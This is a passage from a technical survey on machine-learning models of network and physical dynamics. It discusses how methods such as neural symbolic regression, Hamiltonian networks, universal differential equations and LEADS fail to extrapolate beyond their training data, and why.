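Several methods relax the assumptions behind this procedure. *Interpretable Relational Inference with LLM-Guided Symbolic Dynamics Modeling* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns the connections and the formulas together, while a large language model adds and removes candidate terms. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026), which predicts properties of materials and molecules, keeps a linear correction for what the formula misses. The correction improves the fit, but outside the training data it may bring back the kind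 of error the formula was meant to remove.

Yu, Ding and Li (2025), in *Discovering network dynamics with neural symbolic regression*, search directly for formulas without first fitting L and Q. The formulas are built from three network operations: take the state at the start of each link, take the state at its end, and add up over a unit's links. A formula written this way has the same length for any number of units. A neural network trained on a million random examples guides the search. The method recovered the correct equations of all ten simulated systems they tried, and for one of them this guidance cut the search time from 53,240 seconds to under 7.

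Because the search does not force the answer to be a sum over pairs, it can find laws of other kinds. On measurements of gene activity in yeast, Yu and colleagues found

dxᵢ/dt = sᵢ − γᵢxᵢ + β S(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ)

where S(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises from 0 to 1, and sᵢ, γᵢ, β and Aᵢⱼ are fitted constants. This cut the prediction error by 60% compared with the standard model, which applies a bounded function to each neighbour and then adds the results. In the new formula the sum comes first, so a gene's effect depends on what the other genes are doing. If two genes each contribute 2 to the sum, the first raises S from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second only from 0.88 to 0.98. A model with one separate term per pair would have to give the second gene the same effect whether or not the first was active.

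## Where explicit interaction terms still fail

A model with separate neural networks for L and Q can fit its training data perfectly and still split the rate of change wrongly between them, even when the true system has exactly the form that the model assumes.

### An ambiguity between self-dynamics and interaction

Suppose every unit in the training network has k neighbours. For any function g of a unit's own state, adding g(xᵢ) to the interaction term Q and subtracting k·g(xᵢ) from the self-dynamics L leaves every unit's rate of change the same, because Q is summed over the k neighbours and the two changes cancel. The altered model therefore fits the recordings exactly as well as the true one, but its predicted rate of change for a unit with k′ neighbours is wrong by (k′ − k)·g(xᵢ).

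For example, let every town in an epidemic have 10 neighbours, and let g(x) = 0.1x. Towns really recover at the rate L = −x. The altered model has L = −2x and an extra 0.1xᵢ from each neighbour, and the two errors cancel. On a town with 60 neighbours they leave an error of 5x, five times the true recovery rate. (This is an illustration worked out here, not a published experiment.)

Two units in the training network with different numbers of neighbours remove the ambiguity only at states they both visit. If a unit with 10 neighbours and a unit with 20 both pass through the state x, the altered model fits both only if g(x) = 0. If the best-connected units stay at values that no other unit reaches, the training data still do not constrain g at those values.

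A similar confusion can arise when the coupling is weak. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional reduction of higher-order interactions enables chaotic network reconstruction*, studied chaotic units in which each neighbour contributes h(xⱼ) − h(xᵢ). A hub has far more neighbours than average, so the sum of h(xⱼ) over its k neighbours, whose values are nearly independent, is almost constant. Its total interaction is then roughly a constant minus k·h(xᵢ), which looks like self-dynamics. To find the hubs, their method fits each unit as if it were isolated and picks out the units with unusual coefficients. It then estimates the self-dynamics from the other units and subtracts it from the hubs' rates of change, which leaves the coupling. The method relies on some units having many more neighbours than others.

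### Larger networks with hubs

Laber and colleagues tested separate interaction terms in something close to a best case. Their models had the same form as the true equations,

dxᵢ/dt = L(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ h₁(xᵢ) h₂(xⱼ)

with one neural network each for L, h₁ and h₂. Each model's training data were 256 trajectories from random starting states on one 64-unit network. The average number of neighbours was 10 in training and in every test network, up to the largest with 8,192 units.

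They varied how evenly neighbours were spread across units, from fairly even networks to networks with very large hubs, and they varied the clustering, the chance that two neighbours of a unit are neighbours of each other. The table lists the five systems and what happens to a hub's resting state as its number of neighbours k grows.

| System | L(x) | h₁(xᵢ)h₂(xⱼ) | Hub's resting state | Starting states in training |
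|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −x | 1.2(1 − xᵢ)xⱼ | approaches 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Protein interactions | 2 − 2x | −xᵢxⱼ | approaches 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Gene regulation | −x² | √xⱼ/(1 + √xⱼ) | grows as √k | 0 to 5 |
| Population dynamics | −0.5x² | √xⱼ | grows as √k | 0 to 10 |
| Neuronal activity | 0.5 tanh x − 4x | tanh xⱼ | grows as k | 0 to 5 |

All five models generalised to large networks without hubs. With moderate hubs, only the epidemic and protein models did, and the errors of the other three rose substantially. With very large hubs, only the epidemic model's error stayed low. Clustering affected the errors much less than hubs did.

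In a second experiment, the models were trained on networks with moderate hubs and clustering and tested on networks with other properties. At 64 units, the error was the same or lower on networks with smaller hubs and less clustering, and higher on networks with larger hubs and more clustering. At 8,192 units, the error rose for four of the systems whatever the properties of the test network, and most for neuronal activity. The epidemic model's error stayed low unless the hubs were larger than in training.

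### Why hubs cause errors

Laber and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because a hub's state can lie far outside the training range. In the population system, a unit with 10 neighbours in the same state as itself is at equilibrium when 0.5x² = 10√x, which gives x ≈ 7.4. A hub with 1,000 such neighbours is at equilibrium when 0.5x² = 1,000 × 2.71, which gives x ≈ 74. In a training network of 64 units, a unit can have at most 63 such neighbours, which would put its equilibrium at about 18.5.

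Suppose the learned L is exact up to 18.5 and then continues in a straight line, as a ReLU network would. L then gives too little decay at high densities, so the hub settles at about 156 instead of 74. This false resting state is stable because the line slopes downwards.

Laber and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in their trained models. They computed the models' resting states on networks of up to 4,096 units, and the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian at each. The eigenvalue was negative for all five systems, so the models settled into stable states. On networks with large hubs, however, these were the wrong states, particularly for the population and neuronal systems, and checking long-run stability would not have caught the error.

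The protein system needs another explanation, since its hubs stay between 0 and 1. Relative to the true state, the protein model had the largest error of all five at the best-connected hubs. One likely reason is that a hub's many interactions multiply small errors. A hub with 1,000 typical neighbours has a true resting state of about 0.0056. If the learned h₁ is off by only 0.001, the predicted resting state is about 0.0065, which is 18% too high.

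Within the range of starting states used in training, the learned functions matched the true ones well, even when the training data were noisy. The failures on large networks therefore come mostly from the states and sums that hubs produce, not from a bad split between L and Q.

### Units missing from the data

Laber and colleagues also hid randomly chosen units of the 8,192-unit networks at test time, giving the models only the remaining units and the links between them. On fairly even networks, hiding as few as 10 units raised the error of the epidemic and protein models, and hiding about 100 raised it for most of the others. On networks with very large hubs, the models for gene regulation, population dynamics and neuronal activity were already so inaccurate that hiding units made little difference. Random removal also rarely hits a hub, which may protect these networks.

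Part of this loss would occur even if the model had learned the true equations. If half the units of an even population network are hidden, each remaining unit has about 5 visible neighbours instead of 10, and the true equations, run on the visible part alone, would put it at about 4.6 instead of 7.4.

### Coupling that depends on the training context

In the systems Laber and colleagues studied, a link always had the same effect. Many models instead infer how strongly two units interact from their recent motion, and this inference can rely on coincidences in the training data. If the fast-moving particles in every recording happen to have the stiffest springs, a model could use speed as a sign of stiffness and would then overestimate the force on a fast particle with a soft spring.

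*Rethink GraphODE Generalization within Coupled Dynamical System* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GREAT, a framework that applies two remedies to graph-based neural ODEs. The first splits each unit's encoded history into a static part and a part that changes over time, and penalises overlap between them. Only the changing part enters the differential equation, and the static part rejoins it when the model converts its final state into a prediction. This is meant to stop properties such as material or temperature from influencing the dynamics.

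The second remedy concerns the coupling factor, the number that scales an interaction. The model uses the current state to estimate a weight for each of K possible coupling patterns. A penalty pulls these weights towards 1/K, so that the patterns most common in training do not dominate.

Wan and colleagues tested GREAT on simulated springs, charged particles and linked pendulums. In the out-of-distribution tests, at least one constant lay outside its training range. The springs' interaction strength, for example, was between 0.09 and 0.11 in training and between 0.05 and 0.15 in the test. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the paper's scaled units and compares GREAT with the best of nine other methods, chosen separately for each test.

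| System | Training range: best other method | Training range: GREAT | New range: best other method | New range: GREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 3.892 | 3.687 | 4.021 | 3.619 |
| Charged particles | 2.564 | 2.337 | 2.904 | 2.690 |
| Pendulums | 10.92 | 10.34 | 19.35 | 18.24 |

GREAT had the lowest error in all six tests, by 5% to 10%. Removing either remedy raised the error on springs, and the coupling remedy mattered more outside the training range. These gains are modest, and the shifts were mild. GREAT's error on springs was no higher outside the training range than inside it, so that shift added little difficulty. On pendulums, its error rose by 76% outside the training range, and its lead over the best other method was about 6%.

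The causal argument behind the method requires that static attributes do not affect the motion once the initial state is set. That may be true of a pendulum's temperature, but it is false of its length and mass, which the pendulum test changes. The argument also requires that intervening on the states leaves the coupling factors unchanged. This is true of a spring's stiffness, but not of contact between towns if people stay at home when infections rise.

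The derivation also treats the coupling factors at different times as independent. A spring with constant stiffness violates this, since knowing its stiffness at one moment determines it at every other moment. In GREAT's equation, each coupling factor multiplies a unit's own contribution as well as its neighbours', so lowering the factor also weakens the unit's self-dynamics. The experiments support the two remedies as useful regularisation, but they do not show that the model has found the true couplings.

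### Interactions among three or more units

A sum of pairwise interactions cannot represent every system. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) defines a higher-order interaction as a coupling among three or more units that no sum of pairwise contributions reproduces. Suppose a predator x₂ eats prey x₁ at the rate (1 − 0.5x₃)x₁x₂, because a third species x₃ distracts it. If x₃ stays near 1 in the training data, a pairwise model learns the rate 0.5x₁x₂ and fits well. When the third species disappears, the true rate doubles to x₁x₂, but the model still predicts 0.5x₁x₂.

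Such terms can come from variables that nobody recorded. One of Pérez-Reche's examples is a group of species that compete only by eating the same food. If the food level adjusts quickly, it equals s/(δ + cS), where S is the total number of consumers, s the supply rate, δ the decay rate and c the rate of eating. With all three constants equal to 1, the level is 1/(1 + S), which is close to the pairwise approximation 1 − S when S is small. At S = 1 the approximation gives a food level of 0, but the actual level is 1/2. Adding the food to the model as another unit makes every interaction pairwise again.

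The pairwise coupling between oscillators can seem to change with how closely they move in step. With certain three- and four-way interactions, the population behaves as if its pairwise coupling were K₁ + (K₂ + K₃)R², where R measures synchrony from 0 to 1, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the strengths of the two-, three- and four-way terms. If K₁ = 1 and K₂ + K₃ = 2, this coupling is 1.02 at R = 0.1 and 2.62 at R = 0.9. A pairwise model fitted while the oscillators are out of step would learn a coupling of about 1 and miss the sudden jump into synchrony that the true system can make as its coupling increases.

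According to Pérez-Reche, flexible pairwise models can accurately fit data from Lotka–Volterra systems with three-way terms, so a good fit does not rule out such terms. A term proportional to x₁x₂x₃ is zero whenever one of the three species is absent, so recordings of only two species at a time contain no information about it, even if they cover every possible pair.

*Stable but Hidden* (2026) calculates how an interaction that is zero throughout the training data affects test error. The fitted model is the same whatever the interaction's strength λ, but the mean squared test error changes by aλ + bλ². The coefficient b is the average square of the missing term over the test conditions at λ = 1, and a depends on the average product of that term and the model's other errors. If a is zero, doubling λ quadruples the added error.

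### Delays

The models described so far assume that units respond to each other's current states. An infected person may not become infectious for days, and a change in a gene's activity takes time to affect other genes. A simple equation with a delay is

dx/dt = −x(t − π/2)

which has the solution x = cos t. Each time x passes through zero its rate of change is −1 on the way down and +1 on the way up. A model whose only input is the current x has to give one answer for both, and the answer with the smallest squared error is 0. The same cancellation happens at every other value of x, so the best such model predicts that x never changes.

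A model with several units may make a more misleading error by learning an interaction that does not exist. If the second unit happens to follow sin t in the training data, dx/dt = −x₂ fits perfectly. The model then wrongly predicts that removing the second unit would stop the first from oscillating.

Including delays helps if they can be identified from the data. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Distributed-Delay Dynamics via the Linear Chain Trick* (2026) fits a separate equation for each candidate delay and compares their errors on held-out data, which were larger for the wrong delays. In *Data-driven Methods for Delay Differential Equations* (2025), a neural network with two adjustable delays found only one of them accurately from a small amount of data, but recovered both when trained on ten trajectories that started from different histories.

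### Units of hidden types

Sharing one L and one Q among all units assumes that they follow the same rules. Suppose half the towns in an epidemic recover at the rate x and the other half at 3x, and the data don't show which towns are which. As in the halved-β example, the best shared fit is roughly an average, −2x, which is wrong for every town. The model could not correctly predict a network made up of only fast-recovering towns.

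Fitting separate self-dynamics for each unit avoids averaging across units but is much harder, because it multiplies the dimension of the search by the number of units (*Autonomous inference of complex network dynamics from incomplete and noisy data*, 2022). The model in *Graph ODE with Factorized Prototypes for Modeling Complicated Interacting Dynamics* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead learns a small set of interaction prototypes and mixes them according to each unit's past trajectory. The mixing weights add up to one, so a unit whose rule lies outside the range of the prototypes still gets the wrong interaction.

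The problem is much easier when the types are known. *Single-Snapshot Inference of Network Couplings from Universal Dynamics at Relative Equilibrium* (2026) describes a method that takes the network and every unit's type as input. In simulations, it recovered the relative coupling strengths between types almost perfectly from the units' states at a single moment.

### A wrong or unknown network

If A leaves out real links, the learned Q compensates for them. Suppose each unit has 10 neighbours but A lists only 5, and the missing neighbours behave like the listed ones. The model then learns an interaction twice as strong as the real one. It predicts well on the training network, but given a complete A for another network, it doubles every interaction.

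Learning A from the trajectories brings back the underdetermination of the law itself, since different networks can produce the same recordings. *Fundamental limitations of network reconstruction* (2015) gives an example with the Lotka–Volterra equations for many species,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ)

in which two different sets of interactions lead to identical trajectories. A simple way for this to happen is that the densities add up to 1 throughout the recordings. Adding any constant c to every aᵢⱼ and subtracting c from every rᵢ then changes nothing, because c·xᵢ times the total cancels c·xᵢ. Two species that do not interact can therefore appear to. If a harvest halves every density, the total falls to 0.5 and the altered model's rates are wrong by −0.5c·xᵢ.

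Strong coupling can also make a network hard to infer, because it can synchronise the units. *Autonomous inference of complex network dynamics* reports that the dynamics become harder to infer as the units become more synchronised. In the same way, observing two ponds that change in step gives no information about the coupling between them.

Recordings also often fail to distinguish direct influence from influence through a third unit. If unit 1 drives unit 2, unit 2 drives unit 3, and unit 2 follows unit 1 closely, a model can fit a link from 1 to 3 that does not exist. *Fundamental Dynamical Units for Physics-Informed Structural Inference from Perturbation Time-Series* (2026) stresses that more perturbation data of the same design cannot in general resolve this. Pushing unit 1 moves unit 3 whether or not the direct link exists, however often the experiment is repeated. Holding unit 2 fixed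 while pushing unit 1 distinguishes the two cases, because unit 3 then responds only if the direct link is real.

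## Building in conservation laws and partly known equations

A model with separate interaction terms builds in the knowledge that units affect each other in pairs. Researchers often also know that a system conserves energy, that some terms of its equations have a certain form, or roughly what the whole law is. Each kind of knowledge can go into a model in a different way, and each rules out only some of the wrong laws that fit the recordings.

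### Learning an energy function

A Hamiltonian neural network, which Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced in 2019, outputs one number H for each state instead of the rates of change. In mechanics H is the energy, and the state consists of positions q and momenta p. The rates of change come from differentiating H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Along any trajectory, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. The model therefore conserves its own H, whatever its parameters are.

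The Lotka–Volterra equations have this form if q = ln y and p = ln x. The conserved quantity becomes H = e^p − 3p + e^q − 1.5q, and its derivatives give the correct growth rates, x − 3 for the predators and 1.5 − y for the prey. A Hamiltonian network trained on the logarithms of the densities cannot produce the false spirals that Yang and colleagues saw, because a spiral towards an equilibrium would cross the curves on which H is constant.

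Other errors remain possible. Suppose the recordings contain only the orbit through (1, 1), where H = 2, and the network learns H + ½(H − 2)² instead of H. This multiplies every rate of change by H − 1. The factor is 1 on the recorded orbit, so the fit is perfect. On the orbit through (6, 1.5), where H is 1.517, the populations follow the right path at about half the right speed. On the orbit through (4, 1.5), where H is 0.733, they go round backwards. All of these predictions conserve the true H exactly. (This is an illustration, not a published experiment.)

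### Which part of the structure does the work

*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) found that, for a given rollout error, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than plain neural ODEs. The tests used simulated pendulums with several links or springs, and rollouts 20 times longer than the training trajectories. The result is evidence against the common assumption that Hamiltonian networks predict well because they conserve energy. Training matches only the slopes of the Hamiltonian, and small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error in the Hamiltonian itself.

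Hamiltonian dynamics also preserve areas in the space of positions and momenta, so neighbouring trajectories never all converge on one point. Gruver and colleagues trained a neural ODE with a penalty for violating this property, but the penalty gave no real benefit.

A much simpler change, fixing dq/dt = v and letting the network learn only the acceleration, closed most of the gap. Because velocity is the rate of change of position, this second-order structure makes half of the vector field exact at every state, including those outside the training data. Hamiltonian networks gain the same structure when H is split into a kinetic energy, quadratic in the momentum, and a potential energy that depends only on position. A gap remained for systems described by angles, where the energy is a simpler function to learn than the accelerations.

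Newer results also suggest that the form of the Hamiltonian H affects how well models generalise to unseen energies. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) compares a standard Hamiltonian network, which computes H with a single network, to one that splits kinetic from potential energy and builds each from small functions shared by all parts of the system. The table gives rollout errors, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

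| System | Standard, training energies | Standard, higher energies | Split and shared, training energies | Split and shared, higher energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000027 | 1.3 | 0.00000004 | 0.00000003 |
| Double pendulum | 0.043 | 1.7 | 0.000003 | 0.000008 |
| Chain of masses and nonlinear springs | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.0049 | 0.065 |

The standard network also obeys Hamilton's equations at the higher energies, but its predictions there are useless. At those energies the pendulum rotates faster through angles it has already visited, so only the momentum is new. The split model has the formula p²/2m built in, which remains correct at higher momenta, while the standard network has to extrapolate an arbitrary function of p. In the chain, higher energies also stretch the springs further than in training, so the shared spring function has to extrapolate, and the error rises 13-fold.

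Li and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. On the chain, removing the split raised the error about 8-fold, and replacing the local functions with global ones raised it about 11-fold. They ran these tests only at the training energies, so they don't show which component matters most at other energies.

### Keeping the known terms

A universal differential equation keeps the terms that a researcher knows and adds a neural network for the rest. Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. If we know how prey grow and predators die but not how they interact, the model is

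dx/dt = 1.5x + N₁(x, y)

dy/dt = −3y + N₂(x, y)

where N₁ and N₂ are networks. Training should bring N₁ close to −xy and N₂ close to xy. The known terms are right at any density, but the networks extrapolate as badly as any others, so a ReLU network trained on small populations would still underestimate predation in large ones.

The known term changes which law training is likely to find, because the network has less to learn, but it does not reduce the set of laws that fit the data. Since N₁ can be any function, 1.5x + N₁ can also be any function, so every false law from the earlier examples is still a candidate.

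If the growth rate α is unknown too, the split between αx and N₁ becomes ambiguous. For example, α = 1.5 with N₁ = −xy gives the same dynamics as α = 0 with N₁ = 1.5x − xy. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, prove that this happens whenever a learned term has the same inputs as a known term with an unknown coefficient, as long as neither the learned term nor that coefficient appears in another equation. If every equation contains a learned function of the whole state and unknown coefficients, the hybrid model is equivalent to a plain neural ODE, so the known terms add no information.

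Restricting the learned term can remove the ambiguity. Loman and colleagues give the example of two substances that activate each other and decay at the same rate d:

dx₁/dt = f(x₂) − d·x₁

dx₂/dt = x₁ − d·x₂

Here f cannot absorb the decay of x₁ because x₁ is not one of its inputs, and perfect recordings of x₂ alone are enough to determine both f and d. In the predator–prey model, we could require N₁ to be zero when there are no predators (y = 0). The prey's growth there is then αx, so recordings that include states with almost no predators determine α. The ambiguity is not always serious in practice. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) studied models of chemical reactions and found that replacing a known part with a neural network sometimes has very little effect on identifiability.

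### Penalties for departing from a given law

A physics penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the learned vector field departs from a given law, but it does not restrict which fields the network can represent. Training evaluates this term only at sampled states, so the penalty does not directly constrain the field elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues combined such a penalty with broader training data in MPINeuralODE, their improved neural ODE for the Lotka–Volterra system. Their baseline, the neural ODE with the false spirals, has about 67,000 parameters and trained on 32 starting states, with densities between 0.1 and 10. They added two ingredients:

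1. The physics penalty is the mean squared difference between the learned rates of change and those of a reference law. They compute it at the states on both the predicted and the true trajectories, and give it a weight of 10 in the loss.
2. The broader data consist of 128 new starting states in each round of training, half of them drawn so that very low densities are common. They also cut each trajectory into four segments. Each segment after the first starts where the prediction for the previous one ended, and a second penalty pulls that end point towards the true state.

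The table shows mean squared errors and the average drift in H as a share of its starting value. "Familiar starts" are test states from the baseline's training range, and "new starts" are held-out states from the broader mix. The last row is for a model with the exact Lotka–Volterra form, whose only fitted parameters are α, β, γ and δ.

| Model | Familiar starts | New starts | Drift in H |
|---|---|---|---|
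| Neural ODE | 1.31 | 20.46 | 1.08 |
| With physics penalty | 2.68 | 16.56 | 0.940 |
| With broader data | 2.66 | 16.10 | 0.943 |
| With both (MPINeuralODE) | 3.31 | 15.63 | 0.926 |
| Exact form, four parameters | 0.00000013 | 0.0000032 | 0.0035 |

Together, the two ingredients cut the error on new starts by 24%, but the result is still poor. The drift of 0.926 means H is off by about 93% of its starting value on average, so the predicted populations leave their true orbits. The error on familiar starts more than doubled. The new starts come from the same mix as the broader training data, so this hardly tests extrapolation for the models in the third and fourth rows.

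The method section gives the true Lotka–Volterra field, with the true constants, as the reference law in the penalty, although the abstract says the method uses "no knowledge of the governing equations". Anyone who has that field can simulate it without the network. For a researcher without the equations, the fair result is the 16.10 obtained with broader data alone. Knowing the exact law improved on this by only 3%.

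The four-parameter model recovered its constants to about one part in a million. This was easy because the model was fitted directly to the true rates of change, without noise. Two states are enough to determine the constants in the prey equation. At (4, 1.5) the rate is 0, so 4α = 6β, and at (3, 1) it is 1.5, so 3α − 3β = 1.5. Solving these gives α = 1.5 and β = 1. The result shows how much the correct form of the equations helps, but not how well the method would work on real recordings.

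Yang and colleagues support their design with a bound on the prediction error after time t:

error ≤ (e^(Lt) − 1)/L × (largest error in the learned rates along the predicted trajectory)

L measures how fast the true vector field can change from state to state. The penalty reduces the second factor, and the broader data extend the region where this happens. But L is at least 3 for this system, since the Jacobian at the equilibrium can stretch a deviation by that factor. Over the 30 time units of the test, the first factor is at least 4 × 10³⁸, so the bound is too loose to indicate the size of the actual errors.

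In *PHDME*, Tan, Givens and colleagues (2026) use a penalty that does not require complete equations. They first fit an energy function to sparse recordings, then compute the penalty from it while training a second model that generates whole trajectories at once. The researcher must still supply the form of the terms that connect the parts of the system and drain energy from it, including the type of friction.

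### When the interaction changes

A conserved quantity usually depends on the coupling strength. In the Lotka–Volterra system, H contains the term βy. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, the old H changes at half the rate of the predator density. From the state (3, 1.5), the predator density rises to about 5.27, and the old H rises from 0.60 to 2.48. The structure of a Hamiltonian network trained at β = 1 forces it to keep the old H at 0.60. This is the lowest possible value of the old H and occurs only at (3, 1.5), so the network wrongly predicts that both populations stay constant.

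Supplying the coupling strength as an input helps only if the learned energy continues correctly beyond the training values. Choi (2026), in *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks*, tested this on two oscillators with the energy

H = ½(p₁² + p₂²) + (1 − e^(−x))² + (1 − e^(−y))² + cxy

Each oscillator moves regularly on its own, so any chaos comes from the coupling c. The training data had c = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, where most motion is regular, and the test went up to c = 1.1. Choi measured chaos by the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. At c = 1.1 the true exponent was 0.172, but a conventionally trained Hamiltonian network gave 0.102, so its motion was too regular even though it conserved its learned energy. Averaging 20 such networks gave 0.106, which suggests that they share a bias.

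A Hamiltonian network with fixed random weights and a trained final layer gave 0.168. Choi suggests that choosing the scale of the random weights by accuracy within the training range favoured a simpler dependence on c, but has not isolated the cause. Both kinds of network have the same conservation structure, so the difference must come from how training extends H to new values of c.

A named coefficient is easier to change, because in a model with the term βxy a researcher can set β to 0.5 and leave everything else alone. Halving N₁ in a universal differential equation, or the output of an interaction network, works only if the model has correctly separated the interaction from the other terms. If α = 0 and N₁ = 1.5x − xy, halving N₁ also halves the prey's growth. Splitting a Hamiltonian into kinetic and potential energy does not isolate β either, because the part that depends on ln y contains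 both βy and α ln y.

A physics penalty with an out-of-date reference law makes it harder for a model to fit changed dynamics. Suppose new recordings come from β = 0.5 while the penalty still uses β = 1. At (3, 1.5), the prey rate is 2.25 in the data but 0 under the old law. If the data loss also measured errors in the rates, a penalty weight of 10 would put the minimum of the combined loss at a rate of 2.25/11, about 0.20. Yang and colleagues warn that a wrong reference law could bias forecasts without being noticed in settings where safety matters.

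### The cost of a wrong prior

Real mechanical systems lose energy, and a model that conserves energy cannot represent this. In a Hamiltonian model of the Duffing system, for example, a particle released at x = −10 would swing across both valleys forever, because the model has no attractors.

Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, measured how much friction it takes to cause harm. They used Lagrangian networks, which resemble Hamiltonian networks but take velocities as inputs instead of momenta, and compared four models:

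- a Lagrangian network that conserves energy;
- the same network with an extra force from an unrestricted neural network;
- the same network with an extra force that can only remove energy;
- a neural network with no built-in physics.

They simulated a double pendulum with friction matched to a real one, then with higher and lower friction. With no friction, the energy-conserving network did about as well as the two networks with extra forces. At 5% of the matched friction, it no longer had an advantage over the network without physics, even though the average friction was only about 1/50,000 of the force of gravity.

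The table gives results at normal friction, for a real double pendulum with only five training recordings, and for an industrial robot arm. Divergence time is how long a prediction lasts before the angle of the pendulum's lower arm is wrong by 180 degrees, capped at 5 seconds. For the robot arm, the models predicted joint forces.

| Model | Simulated pendulum, divergence time | Simulated pendulum, energy error (J²) | Real pendulum, divergence time | Robot, R² |
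|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserves energy | 1.59 s | 0.00084 | 1.51 s | 57.5% |
| Unrestricted extra force | 3.88 s | 0.0000049 | 1.64 s | 74.4% |
| Force that only removes energy | 4.16 s | 0.0000032 | 1.75 s | 88.8% |
| No built-in physics | 3.28 s | 0.000011 | 1.48 s | 88.1% |

On the simulated pendulum and the robot, the wrong prior gave much worse results than no prior. On the real pendulum, the energy-conserving network did about as well as the network without physics, probably because five recordings are too few for either to do well. A correct prior may also add little, since on the robot the network without physics came within a percentage point of the best model.

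The third model writes the extra force as −D·v, where v is the velocity and D is a learned matrix with only positive eigenvalues. This force is zero at rest and always opposes the motion overall, so it cannot stand in for gravity or a spring. An unrestricted force can replace the energy function completely, much as a free term in a universal differential equation can absorb the known terms. Seabourne and Cicirello prove that the split between energy and friction is unique if the forces are known for all positions, velocities and accelerations. Recordings of free motion are not enough, because doubling the masses, the potential energy and the friction leaves free motion unchanged, even though the doubled model would accelerate half as much when pushed.

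A unique split lets a researcher update one part at a time. If a joint wears out, its friction changes but its mass does not, so retraining the friction term D is enough. But without external input, such a model always settles to rest, so it cannot represent a system that keeps itself oscillating, like the cell cycle. It also cannot represent friction that depends on past motion. Where data were sparse, it overestimated friction.

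An energy-based model can also include friction through a learned force. *Learning Deterministic and Stochastic Forced Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) adds such a force to Hamilton's equations and proves that the resulting networks can approximate any system of that kind. Another way is to let the energy function depend explicitly on time. The choice of inputs then matters, according to *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026). Given ordinary momentum but not time as inputs, a Hamiltonian network trained on a damped system learned the sum of kinetic and potential energy instead of the system's actual Hamiltonian.

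Building in weaker assumptions is sometimes safer. Gruver and colleagues trained models on simulated walking and hopping robots, which gain and lose energy through their motors and contact with the ground. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot because they had difficulty fitting even the training data. Models that built in only dq/dt = v, the definition of velocity, did best, since this equation holds with or without friction.

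Another option is to learn the structure from data. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Learned Dynamics by Learning Pseudometrics and Constraint Manifolds* (Lin, Chou and Berenson, 2024) presents a method for finding and removing inputs that do not affect a robot's motion. A wheeled robot on a flat floor moves the same way wherever it is, so a model without position as an input cannot fail because the robot is in a new place. The method also learns constraints, such as the robot being unable to slide sideways, and corrects each prediction to satisfy them. It improved predictions far from the training states for a real wheeled robot and a simulated quadcopter. The method assumes that an input that is irrelevant in the training data is irrelevant everywhere. If the robot moves to a floor that slopes in places, its position does affect its motion, but the model no longer has position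 as an input.

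## Learning a family of systems and predicting past a tipping point

A model cannot learn the effect of a constant that never changes in its training data, so researchers often train on recordings from many versions of a system, each with different values for its constants. They usually call these versions environments.

Fitting one function of the state to all the recordings gives only an average, as in the halved-β example. Training a separate model for each version wastes data, because each model has to learn from scratch what the versions have in common. The methods below share most of the model across versions and let a small part differ.

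### A shared model with a few adjustable numbers

Many of these methods use some form of the rule

θ = θ_c + l·θ_v

θ is the full list of a model's parameters for one version of the system. All versions share θ_c and θ_v, but each has its own feature l, which is a number or a short list of numbers.

Suppose the model of the prey is dx/dt = c₁x + c₂xy, and the recordings come from systems with β = 1 and β = 0.5. The rule (c₁, c₂) = θ_c + lθ_v fits both with θ_c = (1.5, −0.75) and θ_v = (0, −1), using l = 0.25 for β = 1 and l = −0.25 for β = 0.5. For a new system with β = 0.25, only l has to change, to −0.5, which gives c₂ = −0.25. This works at any β because the parameters are the coefficients of the true equation. A neural network's parameters are not, so a step along θ_v may have the right effect only within the training range.

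Yin and colleagues applied the idea to functions instead of parameters. Their method, LEADS, models version e as f + g_e, where f is a network shared by all versions and g_e is a network for that version alone. Many choices of f and g_e fit the data equally well, including f = 0 with g_e modelling all of the dynamics. LEADS therefore penalises large or steep g_e, and they prove that a strictly convex penalty makes the best split unique. In their linear example, the shared part is the average of the versions, which is a good starting point for modelling a new one.

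They tested LEADS on ten versions of the Lotka–Volterra system, with one trajectory of 20 points from each. The mean squared test error was 0.508 for a single network trained on all the data, 0.0080 for ten separate networks, and 0.0012 for LEADS. LEADS without the penalty had an error of 0.0031. For a new version, they froze f and trained a new g_e on one trajectory. This soon gave a lower error than a network trained from scratch ever reached, while f without any g_e could not predict the new version. They drew the new versions from the same range of constants as the old ones, so the test involved little extrapolation.

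In *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022) represent the differences between versions of a system with at most two numbers. For a new version, they fit only these numbers to one trajectory. They also prove a result that suggests why so few may be enough. If the equations depend linearly on d varying constants, the gradients of the loss at the shared parameters θ_c, taken across all versions, span at most d dimensions. The result holds only at θ_c, so training includes a penalty that keeps each version's parameters close to it.

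### Adapting without retraining

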